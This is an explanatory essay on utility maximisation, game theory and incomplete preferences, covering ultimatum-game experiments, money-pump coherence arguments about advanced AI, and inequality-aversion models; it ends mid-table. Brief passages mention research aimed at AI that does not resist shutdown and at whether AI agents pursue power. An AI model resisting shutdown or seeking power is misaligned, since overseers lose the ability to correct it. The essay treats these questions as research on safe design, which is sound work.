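# Agents that do not maximise a utility function: fair play, reciprocity and satisficing in dealings with others

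## Utility functions, games and the problem of choosing between equilibria

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An agent, such as a person, firm or computer program that makes choices, is a maximiser if it picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Much of economics, and much theoretical work on advanced AI, assumes that a rational agent is a maximiser. Critics reject this assumption, and some describe agents that instead play fair, treat others as others have treated them, or settle for what is good enough. The difference matters most when agents deal with one another, so the dispute draws heavily on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

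### Preferences, gambles and utilities

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, the two central concepts in decision theory are preferences and the prospects or options that an agent has preferences over. Utilities represent those preferences.

Suppose an agent must choose between 40 dollars for certain and a coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails. The toss pays 50 dollars on average, so an agent that cared only about average winnings would take it. But this agent assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, 6 to winning 40 dollars and 10 to winning 100 dollars. The expected utility of the toss is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which is less than 6, so the agent takes the certain 40 dollars. If the chance of winning rose to 70%, the expected utility of the gamble would be 7 and the agent would gamble. The utility of 40 dollars is set at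 6 because the agent would be indifferent between the two options if the chance of winning were 60%.

An agent's choices fix its utilities only up to scale and zero point. If we double these utilities and add 3, they become 3, 15 and 23. The toss now has an expected utility of 13, still below 15, and every other choice between gambles also stays the same. In general, if a function *u* represents an agent's choices, so does *au* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Stretching the scale unevenly can change the choices. Squaring the original utilities, for example, gives 0, 36 and 100, which keeps the ranking, but the toss (50) now beats the certain money (36). Since each agent's scale is arbitrary, two agents' choices don't show whether 6 for one is more or less than 6 for the other, so nobody can follow a fairness rule such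 as "give both the same utility" without some further way to line up the scales.

An agent that maximises a utility function need not be selfish. A player's material payoff is the money or goods it receives, not counting any concern for fairness. Its utility can depend on anything it has preferences about, including what happens to other people. Someone who gives up 10 dollars to help a stranger may still be maximising a utility function.

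*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the slogan of expected utility theory as "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The entry distinguishes using the theory to describe how people should decide from using it, as classical economics often does, to describe how they actually decide. The dispute here is over the first use, which rests on axioms about consistent preference, some of which critics of maximising reject.

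### The prisoner's dilemma

An agent acting alone with known probabilities can maximise its expected utility by choosing the best action, or any of those tied for best. When there is a second agent, the probabilities depend on what that agent will do, which depends on what it expects the first to do. Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for equilibria. An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan for what a player would do in every situation that could arise in the game.

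The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example. Ann and Bob each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. The table gives their payoffs, Ann's first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose for now that each player cares only about its own payoff. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. She does better by defecting either way, and by symmetry so does Bob. Mutual defection is therefore an equilibrium, since a player who switched alone would drop from 1 to 0. It is also the only one, because in every other cell at least one player is cooperating and would gain by defecting.

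Yet both players would prefer 3 each to 1 each. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change could make one player better off without making another worse off. Mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal, and so are the two lopsided outcomes, because any change that helps the player with 0 hurts the player with 5. Two players who each maximise their own payoff reach mutual defection, the only outcome in the table that is not Pareto optimal.

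A single round has a definite answer, but a repeated game may not. Suppose that after each round there is a probability *p* that Ann and Bob play again, and that each follows the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever". If both keep to the rule, each expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*). A player who defects now gets 5 in this round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Keeping to the rule is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more, so lasting cooperation is then an equilibrium. But "always defect" is also an equilibrium, because nobody gains by cooperating with a player who never will. The agents' utilities and the rules of the game therefore don't determine which equilibrium they end up in.

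### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money. If the other player, the responder, accepts, they divide the money as proposed; if not, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 dollars, offers are in whole dollars, and both players again care only about their own money.

Any split of the money can be an equilibrium outcome. Suppose the proposer offers 4 dollars, and the responder's strategy is to accept 4 or more and reject anything less. The proposer keeps 6 and cannot gain by changing her offer, since a higher one would leave her with less and a lower one would leave her with nothing. The responder gets 4 and would get nothing by rejecting it. The same reasoning works for every whole-dollar offer from 0 to 10, so there are eleven possible divisions. The players can even waste the money in equilibrium. If the responder would reject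 every offer and the proposer offers nothing, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Pareto optimality rules out the waste, but it doesn't help choose among the eleven divisions, because moving from one to another gives one player more only by giving the other less.

Game theorists usually narrow down the equilibria by reasoning backwards from the last move. Suppose the responder plans to reject any offer below 4 dollars but is offered 1. If she cares only about money, she accepts, because rejecting would leave her with nothing. Her plan could be part of a Nash equilibrium only because, in that equilibrium, the proposer doesn't offer less than 4. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard than Nash's, rules out such plans by requiring the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach. Under this standard, the responder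 accepts any positive offer. The proposer can work this out, so she offers 1 dollar, or nothing if she expects the responder, who is indifferent at zero, to accept. If the money can be divided more finely, the proposer keeps nearly everything, which is how Araujo and Uhlig (2026) state the standard prediction in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*.

This prediction assumes that players care only about their own money and that the responder cannot commit to a response in advance. If she could irrevocably commit to rejecting any offer under 5, and the proposer knew it, the proposer's best offer would be 5.

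### What people do

People play the game quite differently. In the first ultimatum experiment, which Güth and colleagues published in 1982, proposers divided sums of 4 to 10 German marks and offered 36.7% on average, and one responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003), who describe this experiment in *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments*, pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was about 40% of the sum and that responders rejected about 16% of offers. Among students, the most common offer is typically an equal split, and responders reject offers of 20% about half the time, according to Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*.

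Small stakes do not seem to fully explain these results. The median sum in the pooled results was only 10 dollars, but some experimenters used sums of up to 17.6% of a country's yearly income per head. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that going from the smallest sum to the largest lowered the share offered by less than 6 percentage points. Rejections became rarer as the sums grew, but Henrich and colleagues cite an American experiment in which responders still rejected offers of around 20% of 400 dollars.

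A more serious worry was that nearly all the players were university students. So Henrich, Boyd and their co-authors took the game to 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers in 12 countries. There, 564 pairs played once each, anonymously, for a day's local wages or more. Average offers ranged from 26% to 58% of the sum, a far wider range than among students. The average offer was 26% among Machiguenga farmers in the Peruvian Amazon, and responders there rejected only one offer, although more than three quarters of the offers were below 30%. The Tsimane of Bolivia rejected none of 70 offers. Hadza foragers in Tanzania rejected 24% of all offers, including 9 of the 21 that were a fifth of the sum or less. Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half. In about half the societies, responders behaved roughly as predicted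 for self-interested players, though in some of these hardly anyone received a low offer. Proposers did not behave as predicted in any of the societies. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and gained more from working together in daily life.

For a second round, Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, standardised the stake at one day's wage and had each responder decide in advance which offers to accept, in steps of 10%. This shows how people would respond to offers they never receive. The full study, which included two other games, covered 1,762 adults in 15 populations. Overall, 56.5% of responders would reject an offer of 10%, but the figure was under 15% in five societies and over 60% in four. Sex, age, education, income and wealth explained little of the difference between populations.

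Generous offers are weaker evidence of fairness than they seem, because a proposer who expects low offers to be rejected has a selfish reason to be generous. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?*, a unit of an economics textbook, shows this for the Kenyan farmers from the second study. Farmers accepted half the sum every time, 40% in 96% of cases and 30% in only 52%. A proposer could therefore expect 50% of the sum from offering half, 0.96 × 60 = 58% from offering 40%, and 0.52 × 70 = 36% from offering 30%. The best offer for a selfish proposer was 40%, and about half the farmers made it. American students were more willing to accept low offers, so the best offer to them was 30%, with an expected return of about 60%. This was also the offer students made most often.

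That explanation is incomplete. In the dictator game, where the responder cannot refuse, students still give away 20% to 30% on average, although the most common choice is to give nothing. In the first cross-cultural study, average offers exceeded the estimated income-maximising offer in every group for which the researchers could calculate one, though a proposer who dislikes risk might also offer more.

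Rejections are harder to explain by an interest in money alone, since the responder gives up a sure gain in a game played only once. They also depend on the circumstances. In an experiment reported by CORE Econ, two responders faced the same proposer, and only one of them had to accept for the deal to go through. Each responder rejected less often than a single responder did, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% to 26%. With two responders, a refusal may cost the proposer nothing, so it is a poor way to punish her.

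These results show that many of the responders were not maximising their own money. They may still have been maximising a utility function, since a person who would sooner have nothing than be treated badly can have one that ranks outcomes that way. Nor can an experiment on what people do settle what a rational agent ought to do. The results do show that choosing between equilibria is a real problem. Most of the farmers' offers were 40%, and they often refused anything less, which looks much like the 4-dollar equilibrium described above. The students' behaviour is closer to a 3-dollar equilibrium. Henrich and colleagues similarly note that their results fit models in which local learning leads different groups to different "cultural" equilibria.

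### Too many equilibria

A lone agent can decide what to do by maximising, but when several agents maximise at once there are often many equilibria, and maximising does not determine which one to choose. Sometimes any of them will do, as when two drivers meet on a road and can either both keep left or both keep right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* recounts the economist Thomas Schelling's view that people in such cases coordinate on "focal points", outcomes that stand out to everyone involved. Bargaining is harder because the parties want different equilibria, and a split that seems obvious to one may seem unfair to the other. Subgame perfection settles the one-shot ultimatum game between selfish players, but it does not always single out one equilibrium. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma above, lasting cooperation and permanent defection are both subgame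 perfect when *p* is high enough.

Maximising its own payoff can leave an agent's choice open or lead to an outcome as poor as mutual defection, and there are several proposals for what should guide the agent in such cases. Some economists include fairness in the agent's preferences, so that fair outcomes or fair treatment add to its utility, which changes the game. Others leave the preferences alone and argue that a maximiser has reason to adopt fairness as a policy because of how other agents will respond. A more radical proposal is that fair play is an aim outside the utility function, which guides the agent's choice where maximising alone does not settle it. An agent might also satisfice, accepting the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

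## The case that rational agents must maximise a utility function, and the challenge to it

An agent can have an aim outside its utility function only if it can be rational without being a maximiser. The usual argument that rational agents must be maximisers starts from a theorem about consistent preferences, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Critics accept the theorem but dispute a further argument, that agents who violate its axioms will throw away things they value.

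### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between gambles, and a sure outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 100%. It has four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
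- **Independence.** If the agent prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when both come with the same chance of getting Z instead.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up a certain Y for a good enough chance of X with Z as the alternative, and will keep Y if the chance of Z is too high.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

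The agent in the previous section illustrates the proof. It was indifferent between 40 dollars and a 60% chance of 100 dollars, so 40 dollars had a utility of 6 on a scale from 0 to 10. The axioms together guarantee that, for every outcome between the best and the worst, the agent finds some chance of the best outcome equally good, and that chance gives the outcome's utility. Independence then allows us to swap an outcome inside a gamble for its equivalent. For example, a coin toss between 40 dollars and nothing is as good as a coin toss between a 60% chance of 100 dollars and nothing, which is a 30% chance of 100 dollars. Both have an expected utility of 3. Every gamble reduces in this way to some chance of the best outcome, and the agent prefers whichever gamble reduces to the larger chance.

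People often violate the axioms. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from each option, so the independence axiom rules out this combination of preferences.

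We can't tell from the theorem whether such people are making a mistake, because it only describes agents who satisfy the axioms. Completeness is especially hard to defend by intuition. The game theorist Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, in a remark quoted in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026).

### Money pumps and the coherence argument

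The coherence argument is meant to show what goes wrong for agents who violate the axioms. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) gives the example of an agent with circular preferences, which prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose it has an apple and will pay 1 cent for each improvement. It pays 1 cent to swap the apple for a quince, another to swap the quince for a pear, and a third to swap the pear for an apple. It now has an apple again but has lost 3 cents. After a hundred rounds it has lost 3 dollars, although it found every trade worthwhile.

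The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument roughly as follows. For each axiom there is a money pump that works on any agent that violates it. Developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, and an agent that falls for money pumps isn't very competent. So advanced AI will satisfy the axioms, and by the theorem it will act as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates any utilities.

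Yudkowsky's version also covers completeness. If an agent has no preference between two goods, it has no reason to object when a trader swaps them in whichever direction helps to complete a cycle. Yudkowsky then appeals to the Complete Class Theorem, a result in statistics. One policy dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and worse in none. The theorem shows that, for agents with complete and transitive preferences, a policy is undominated only if it maximises expected utility under some assignment of probabilities to the circumstances.

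Yudkowsky also challenged his critics to give an example of something that powerfully steers the future, doesn't look like a maximiser and still avoids dominated strategies. A rock doesn't qualify because, although it isn't an expected utility maximiser in any interesting sense and nobody can pump it for money, it doesn't get anything done. I think this is the most forceful way to put the argument, since it shifts attention from odd preferences about fruit to what effective action requires.

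### Pressure towards coherence

An agent that could lose money in this way won't necessarily change. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways change might come about. The agent may notice its losses and revise its preferences, its makers may design or select agents that waste less, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

In one of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a 1-dollar discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars for access no better than the original. Some utility function would fit this behaviour, as one would fit any behaviour, but Grace argues that if the program prefers its user to have more money, both it and the people who built it still have a reason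 to stop it making deals like these.

Grace expects agents to change in fairly predictable ways. Suppose an agent doesn't care whether it trades anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one. She thinks it is more likely to end up valuing a red ball at exactly 12 blue ones than to acquire an entirely new goal. If she is right, the pressure also makes the agent's preferences more complete, since a definite exchange rate replaces a range.

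AI Impacts, in a page written mainly by Grace, argues that an agent will correct inconsistent preferences only if it can detect the inconsistency, faces a realistic chance of a loss big enough to bother with, cares about that loss, and can alter its preferences. AI Impacts accepts that the pressure to self-correct may often be too weak to matter. Grace points out that hundreds of thousands of years of evolution haven't stopped people from failing Allais's test.

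### Thornley's reply

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that there are no coherence theorems, meaning proofs that any agent who can't be represented as an expected utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. He found that none of the theorems people usually cite proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" theorems do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Anyone who wants to derive completeness therefore has to rely on money-pump arguments, which need further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

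Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even though it has to do something when offered two options, because there are two ways to lack a preference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of 10 dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But an agent with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none after someone adds a dollar to the egg. This agent isn't indifferent, since the extra dollar would then have made it prefer the egg, so it leaves the two options unranked.

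The same thing can happen with gambles. Suppose an agent prefers 40 dollars to any chance of 100 dollars below 50%, prefers the gamble when the chance is above 70%, and has no ranking in between. If getting nothing has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 10, then any utility from 5 to 7 for the 40 dollars fits these preferences, and no single number is the right one. Theorists commonly represent such an agent by a family of utility functions, and the agent prefers one option to another only when all of them agree. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* contains a recent theorem of this type.

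A trader can pump money from an agent that leaves some options unranked. Suppose the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone, but doesn't rank the album against either. If it starts with the egg and the dollar, it may trade them for the album, since it doesn't prefer them to the album. It may then trade the album for the egg alone, since it doesn't prefer the album to the egg. It would then have lost a dollar for nothing, and this can happen even if it knew from the start which trades were coming.

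An agent with circular preferences prefers the result of every trade, but this agent could have refused either trade without going against any preference. Thornley suggests that it follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it would refuse A-minus and keep B. It doesn't regard B as worse than A, so by its own standards it has lost nothing.

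The policy would disadvantage the agent if it sometimes made the agent take an option it liked less. Thornley argues that this can't happen if the agent foresees the trades and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the policy permits D but forbids C, because the agent turned down an option X that it prefers to C. If the agent preferred C to D, it would also prefer X to D, and the policy would forbid D too. If every option still available were worse than X, the agent would have foreseen this and kept X.

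This answers Yudkowsky's point about swapping goods in whichever direction suits the trader. The agent has no preference between A-minus and B, but it has a reason to refuse the swap because it used to have A. It can act on that reason only if it keeps track of its past choices.

The policy is harder to follow when the agent doesn't know what it will be offered. An agent that faces many random offers might have to settle its rankings in advance or risk a dominated strategy. Thornley replies that a maximiser can also be unlucky and end up with something worse than other choices would have given it. This seems right about luck, but it leaves open whether the agent should adopt a complete ranking before it starts trading.

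### Do incomplete preferences last?

Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that it should. They imagine two people, John and David, who share a pizza and trade it for another only if both agree. These are their utilities for the three toppings that cause trouble:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Taken as a single agent, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but does not rank anchovy against either. Their preferences have the same structure as those over A, A-minus and B. If they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. So they miss a route from mushroom to pepperoni that would benefit both.

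Before trading starts, they could sign a contract in which John gives up his first veto and David gives up his second. The pair would then have a complete ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third. One of them might lose from this if one kind of trade came up much more often than the other. Wentworth and Lorell therefore have the contract remove each veto with some probability, chosen so that the pair ends up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this happens 10% of the time, each of them gains 0.1 in expected utility.

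Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with preferences like these has an incentive to complete them. They present this as an intuitive argument that still needs a rigorous version, and mention several gaps. For instance, John and David might disagree about which offers are likely. John and David also ignore the future while trading but plan for it when they sign the contract. Thornley mainly objects that the result depends on the veto rule. An agent that looks ahead can accept anchovy on the way to pepperoni without completing its preferences first.

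Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a rule for such an agent. At each point, the agent picks any plan that is acceptable given its preferences and that no other acceptable plan dominated earlier on. Petersen proved that an agent following the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The proofs also cover cases with uncertainty. They don't require transitive preferences, only that the agent has no cycle containing a strict preference, like the one with the fruit.

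The remaining worry, which Petersen calls the trammelling concern, is that as the agent accumulates past choices, the rule might restrict it so much that it ends up acting as if its preferences were complete. Petersen and Eric Chen, who wrote this part together, compare the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it could have gone either way at the start, so its preferences haven't changed.

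The mule argument assumes that the agent knows what choices lie ahead. Petersen proved that when an agent discovers new choices as it goes, no trammelling occurs if those choices involve only the old outcomes. New outcomes can cause some trammelling. But if the outcomes fall into classes, such that the agent can rank any two outcomes within a class and none across classes, at least one outcome per class stays open to arbitrary choice, however many decisions the agent faces.

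That condition is quite demanding. In the full pizza example, John and David both rank sausage above pepperoni and anchovy, but they can't rank pepperoni against anchovy. The toppings therefore don't fall into separate classes, and the limit doesn't apply. The same is true for any agent that prefers one outcome to two others it can't rank against each other. Petersen has another result that doesn't need the condition, but it only protects choices between options that nothing else beats.

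Wentworth wasn't persuaded by the mule example. He argues that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, the rule doesn't prevent trammelling but makes all of it happen at the first moment. His concern is the practical problem of building an AI that doesn't resist being shut down, and for that purpose he doesn't care whether the agent had to behave a certain way or merely happened to.

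On any single run, an observer might well be able to describe Petersen's agent as a maximiser. Over many runs, the agent may sometimes choose the egg and sometimes the album, and go on doing so after someone adds a dollar to the egg. No single utility function over those outcomes produces this pattern. So the agent differs from a maximiser, and it doesn't incur sure losses as a result. Whether the difference is useful depends on whether one cares about the first choice or about what comes after it.

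### Bales's assessment and later work

Bales also rejects the coherence argument, but mostly for other reasons. He suspects that the money pump for completeness does succeed when the aim is to predict how AI will behave, although he doesn't argue the point in detail. Instead, he considers the continuity axiom unsupported. An agent violates continuity if, for example, it prefers A to B and B to C, but won't accept any risk of C, however small, to get A instead of B. Such an agent would pay a penny to avoid a 10% chance of C, and also to avoid a 0.01% chance, and so on without end. This may seem strange, but it isn't a money pump because the agent isn't guaranteed to lose.

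He also doubts that capable agents will avoid every money pump. Company boards face strong competitive pressure, yet many of them decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Alice and Bob might favour X over Y, Bob and Carol Y over Z, and Carol and Alice Z over X. Boards keep voting, presumably because hardly anyone exploits the cycle or because voting has other advantages. An exploiter would need to know the agent's preferences and control the right goods. They could instead lie to an AI or threaten it, which works just as well on agents that satisfy all four axioms. Full consistency also takes computing power and effort that developers could use to make the AI better at something else.

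Bales ends up with the weaker claim that competitive and design pressures will probably push advanced AI closer to expected utility maximisation than it would otherwise be, especially in situations that come up often or carry a real risk of exploitation. This is close to Grace's view and seems to be about as much as the argument can support. The argument gives no reason to expect an agent to fill gaps in its preferences that never put it at a disadvantage.

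Some more recent work models agents as maximisers while doubting the argument that they must be. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) assumes that AI agents maximise expected utility, because this is the standard assumption in the field. In a note, he says he is sceptical that the threat of sure losses justifies the assumption, and cites Thornley and Bales.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, go further and argue that safe AI needs to depart from the axioms. They say an AI that learns what people want from their choices should allow for unranked options, because people who have to choose between such options may pick differently on different days and look irrational. They also propose that no amount of success at an AI's other tasks should outweigh an instruction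 to shut down. Such an AI would violate continuity, the axiom for which Bales found no money pump.

Giving up completeness creates difficulties when agents choose between gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides between the egg and the album. The first gamble gives the egg on heads and the album on tails. The second gives the album on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails. The second gamble therefore offers the same chances of the egg and the album, with a dollar added to the egg. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that the agent must prefer the second gamble, even though, whichever way the coin lands, it can't rank what the two gambles give. If they are right, an agent can't always choose arbitrarily when the final outcomes are unranked.

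Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proved that incomplete preferences over a rich enough set of options cannot satisfy both independence and another principle that seems obvious. The principle is that an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Complete preferences always satisfy it. Someone who gives up completeness may therefore have to give up either independence or this principle as well. This counts against incomplete preferences as an ideal of rationality, but it isn't a money pump and doesn't show that the agent will lose anything.

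### Incomplete preferences in the ultimatum game

Money pumps involve a trader who offers swaps and an agent who accepts or refuses them. In a game, the other side also has something to gain and tries to predict what the agent will do. One example is the ultimatum game from the previous section, played with 10 dollars and whole-dollar offers. In this example, the proposer cares only about money, while the responder cares about money and respect and has no fixed rate for trading one against the other.

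On the money scale, accepting an offer of *x* dollars scores *x*. On the respect scale it scores *x* − 3.5, because she finds anything under 3.50 insulting. Rejecting scores 0 on both. She prefers to accept offers of 4 or more, which score above 0 on both scales, and prefers to reject an offer of nothing. Offers of 1, 2 and 3 dollars are better than rejection for money but worse for respect, so she doesn't rank them against it. She isn't indifferent, because raising an offer from 2 dollars to 3 doesn't make her prefer it to rejection.

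We can still define an equilibrium as one in which no player has an alternative that it prefers. At an offer of 3 dollars, the responder prefers neither accepting nor rejecting, so either response can be part of an equilibrium. Reasoning backwards, the proposer makes the lowest offer that the responder's strategy accepts, which can be 1, 2, 3 or 4 dollars. When the responder cared only about money, the same reasoning left her with at most 1 dollar. Now she can credibly threaten to refuse 3 dollars, because she does not prefer accepting to refusing.

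We get the same four outcomes by completing her preferences in different ways. If respect has weight *w*, between 0 and 1, and money has weight 1 − *w*, then accepting *x* dollars has utility *x* − 3.5*w*, and she accepts whenever this is positive.

| Weight on respect | Offers she accepts | Proposer's best offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 dollar or more | 1 dollar |
| 0.4 | 2 dollars or more | 2 dollars |
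| 0.7 | 3 dollars or more | 3 dollars |
| 0.95 | 4 dollars or more | 4 dollars |

This match between incomplete preferences and their completions is quite general. In 1959 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley studied two-player games in which each payoff is a list of numbers, one for each thing a player cares about, and related their equilibria to those of ordinary games with weighted payoffs. In 2005 the economist Sophie Bade extended the idea by showing that the Nash equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are the equilibria, taken together, of all the games produced by completing those preferences. Under some further conditions, weighted sums like those in the table are enough to find them all.

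This makes it even harder to predict behaviour from preferences. Games between maximisers often have too many equilibria already, and unranked options can add more. An observer who saw only one play of the game couldn't tell whether the responder had incomplete preferences or put a definite weight on respect. But the result also allows something other than her preferences to guide her choice. She could follow a rule of refusing anything under 4 dollars without ever choosing an option she likes less.

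It is hard to tell from data whether real responders are like this. Kenyan farmers accepted offers of 30% about half the time, which might mean that many of them couldn't rank the offer against rejection, or equally that half of them definitely preferred to accept and the other half to reject. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, show that group data can sometimes settle such questions. They give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that some options can be unranked. They then show how a suitable outside influence on people's choices makes it possible to reject the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences. They applied their methods to voting in Ohio in 2018, but nobody seems to have tried this with ultimatum games.

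Under Thornley's policy, refusing an offer also works like a commitment when the proposer can make a second one. Suppose the responder refuses 3 dollars and the proposer then offers 2. She doesn't rank 2 dollars against getting nothing, so without the earlier offer she could accept. But she has already turned down 3 dollars, which is better than 2, so the policy requires her to refuse. A proposer who knows her policy therefore gains nothing by lowering the offer. However, the policy doesn't stop her from accepting 1 dollar at the outset, because her preferences permit the deal and she hasn't turned down anything better. An agent who is immune to every money pump can therefore still end up with only a tenth of the money.

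## The view that fairness and reciprocity belong in the utility function

Many economists see no conflict between being fair and being a maximiser, because an agent's utility can depend on more than its own material payoff. The difficulty is to say what else a fair agent's utility depends on. Two models from the 1990s differ on this. In one, the agent dislikes inequality, and in the other it wants to repay kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness.

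### Disliking unequal outcomes

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a utility function for people who dislike having either less or more than others. Let *x* be the agent's own material payoff and *y* the other player's. Then:

*U* = *x* − *α* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The term max(*y* − *x*, 0) is the agent's shortfall if it has less than the other player, and zero otherwise. The last term measures the agent's lead in the same way. Alpha and beta are the amounts of utility the agent loses for each dollar of shortfall and lead, respectively. An agent with both at zero is selfish.

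Fehr and Schmidt assume that beta is never larger than alpha, because people mind being behind more than being ahead. They also keep beta below 1, since at 1 a person would be willing to throw away a dollar to narrow her lead by a dollar. Alpha has no upper limit. A player who is behind and has an alpha of 4 would give up a dollar to cost the other player 1.25 dollars.

In the ultimatum game, suppose the proposer offers a share *s* that is less than half. If the responder accepts, she gets *s* and the proposer gets 1 − *s*, so she is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Her utility is *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*). If she rejects, both get nothing and her utility is zero. She is therefore willing to accept when *s* − *α*(1 − 2*s*) is at least zero, which rearranges to:

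*s* ≥ *α* / (1 + 2*α*)

With an alpha of 0.5, the lowest share she accepts is 0.5/2, or 25%. With an alpha of 1, it is 1/3, or about 33%. When the sum is 10 dollars, her utility from accepting each offer is as follows.

| Offer | Utility if alpha is 0.5 | Utility if alpha is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | −3 | −7 |
| 2 dollars | −1 | −4 |
| 3 dollars | 1 | −1 |
| 4 dollars | 3 | 2 |
| 5 dollars | 5 | 5 |

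Even a mild dislike of being behind, such as an alpha of one third, makes her refuse any offer under 20%. But her threshold stays below half however large alpha gets. She also accepts any offer above half, because with beta below 1 the extra money always outweighs her discomfort at being ahead.

The proposer's choice depends on her beta. Giving away a dollar costs her a dollar and narrows her lead by two, so it raises her utility if beta is more than 0.5. A proposer with a beta of 0.6 gets a utility of 4 from keeping all 10 dollars, 4.6 from giving away 3, and 5 from giving away 5. She offers half even if she knows that the responder would accept an offer of zero. She doesn't go beyond half, because she would then lose money and fall behind as well. With a beta of 0.4, the same three choices give her 6, 5.4 and 5, so she offers as little as the responder will accept.

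A proposer who doesn't know the responder's alpha faces the same gamble as the Kenyan farmers in the first section. If she is selfish and thinks alpha is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, an offer of 3 dollars earns her 3.50 on average and an offer of 4 earns her 6, so she offers 4.

### Ordinary game theory with new payoffs

The main attraction of this approach is that it leaves the rest of game theory unchanged. Fehr and Schmidt still assume that players are rational. We replace the material payoffs with utilities and look for equilibria in the usual way.

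Suppose Ann and Bob each have an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section. If Ann defects while Bob cooperates, she is ahead by 5 and her utility is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. Bob is behind by 5 and his utility is −5.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | −5, 2.5 |
| Ann defects | 2.5, −5 | 1, 1 |

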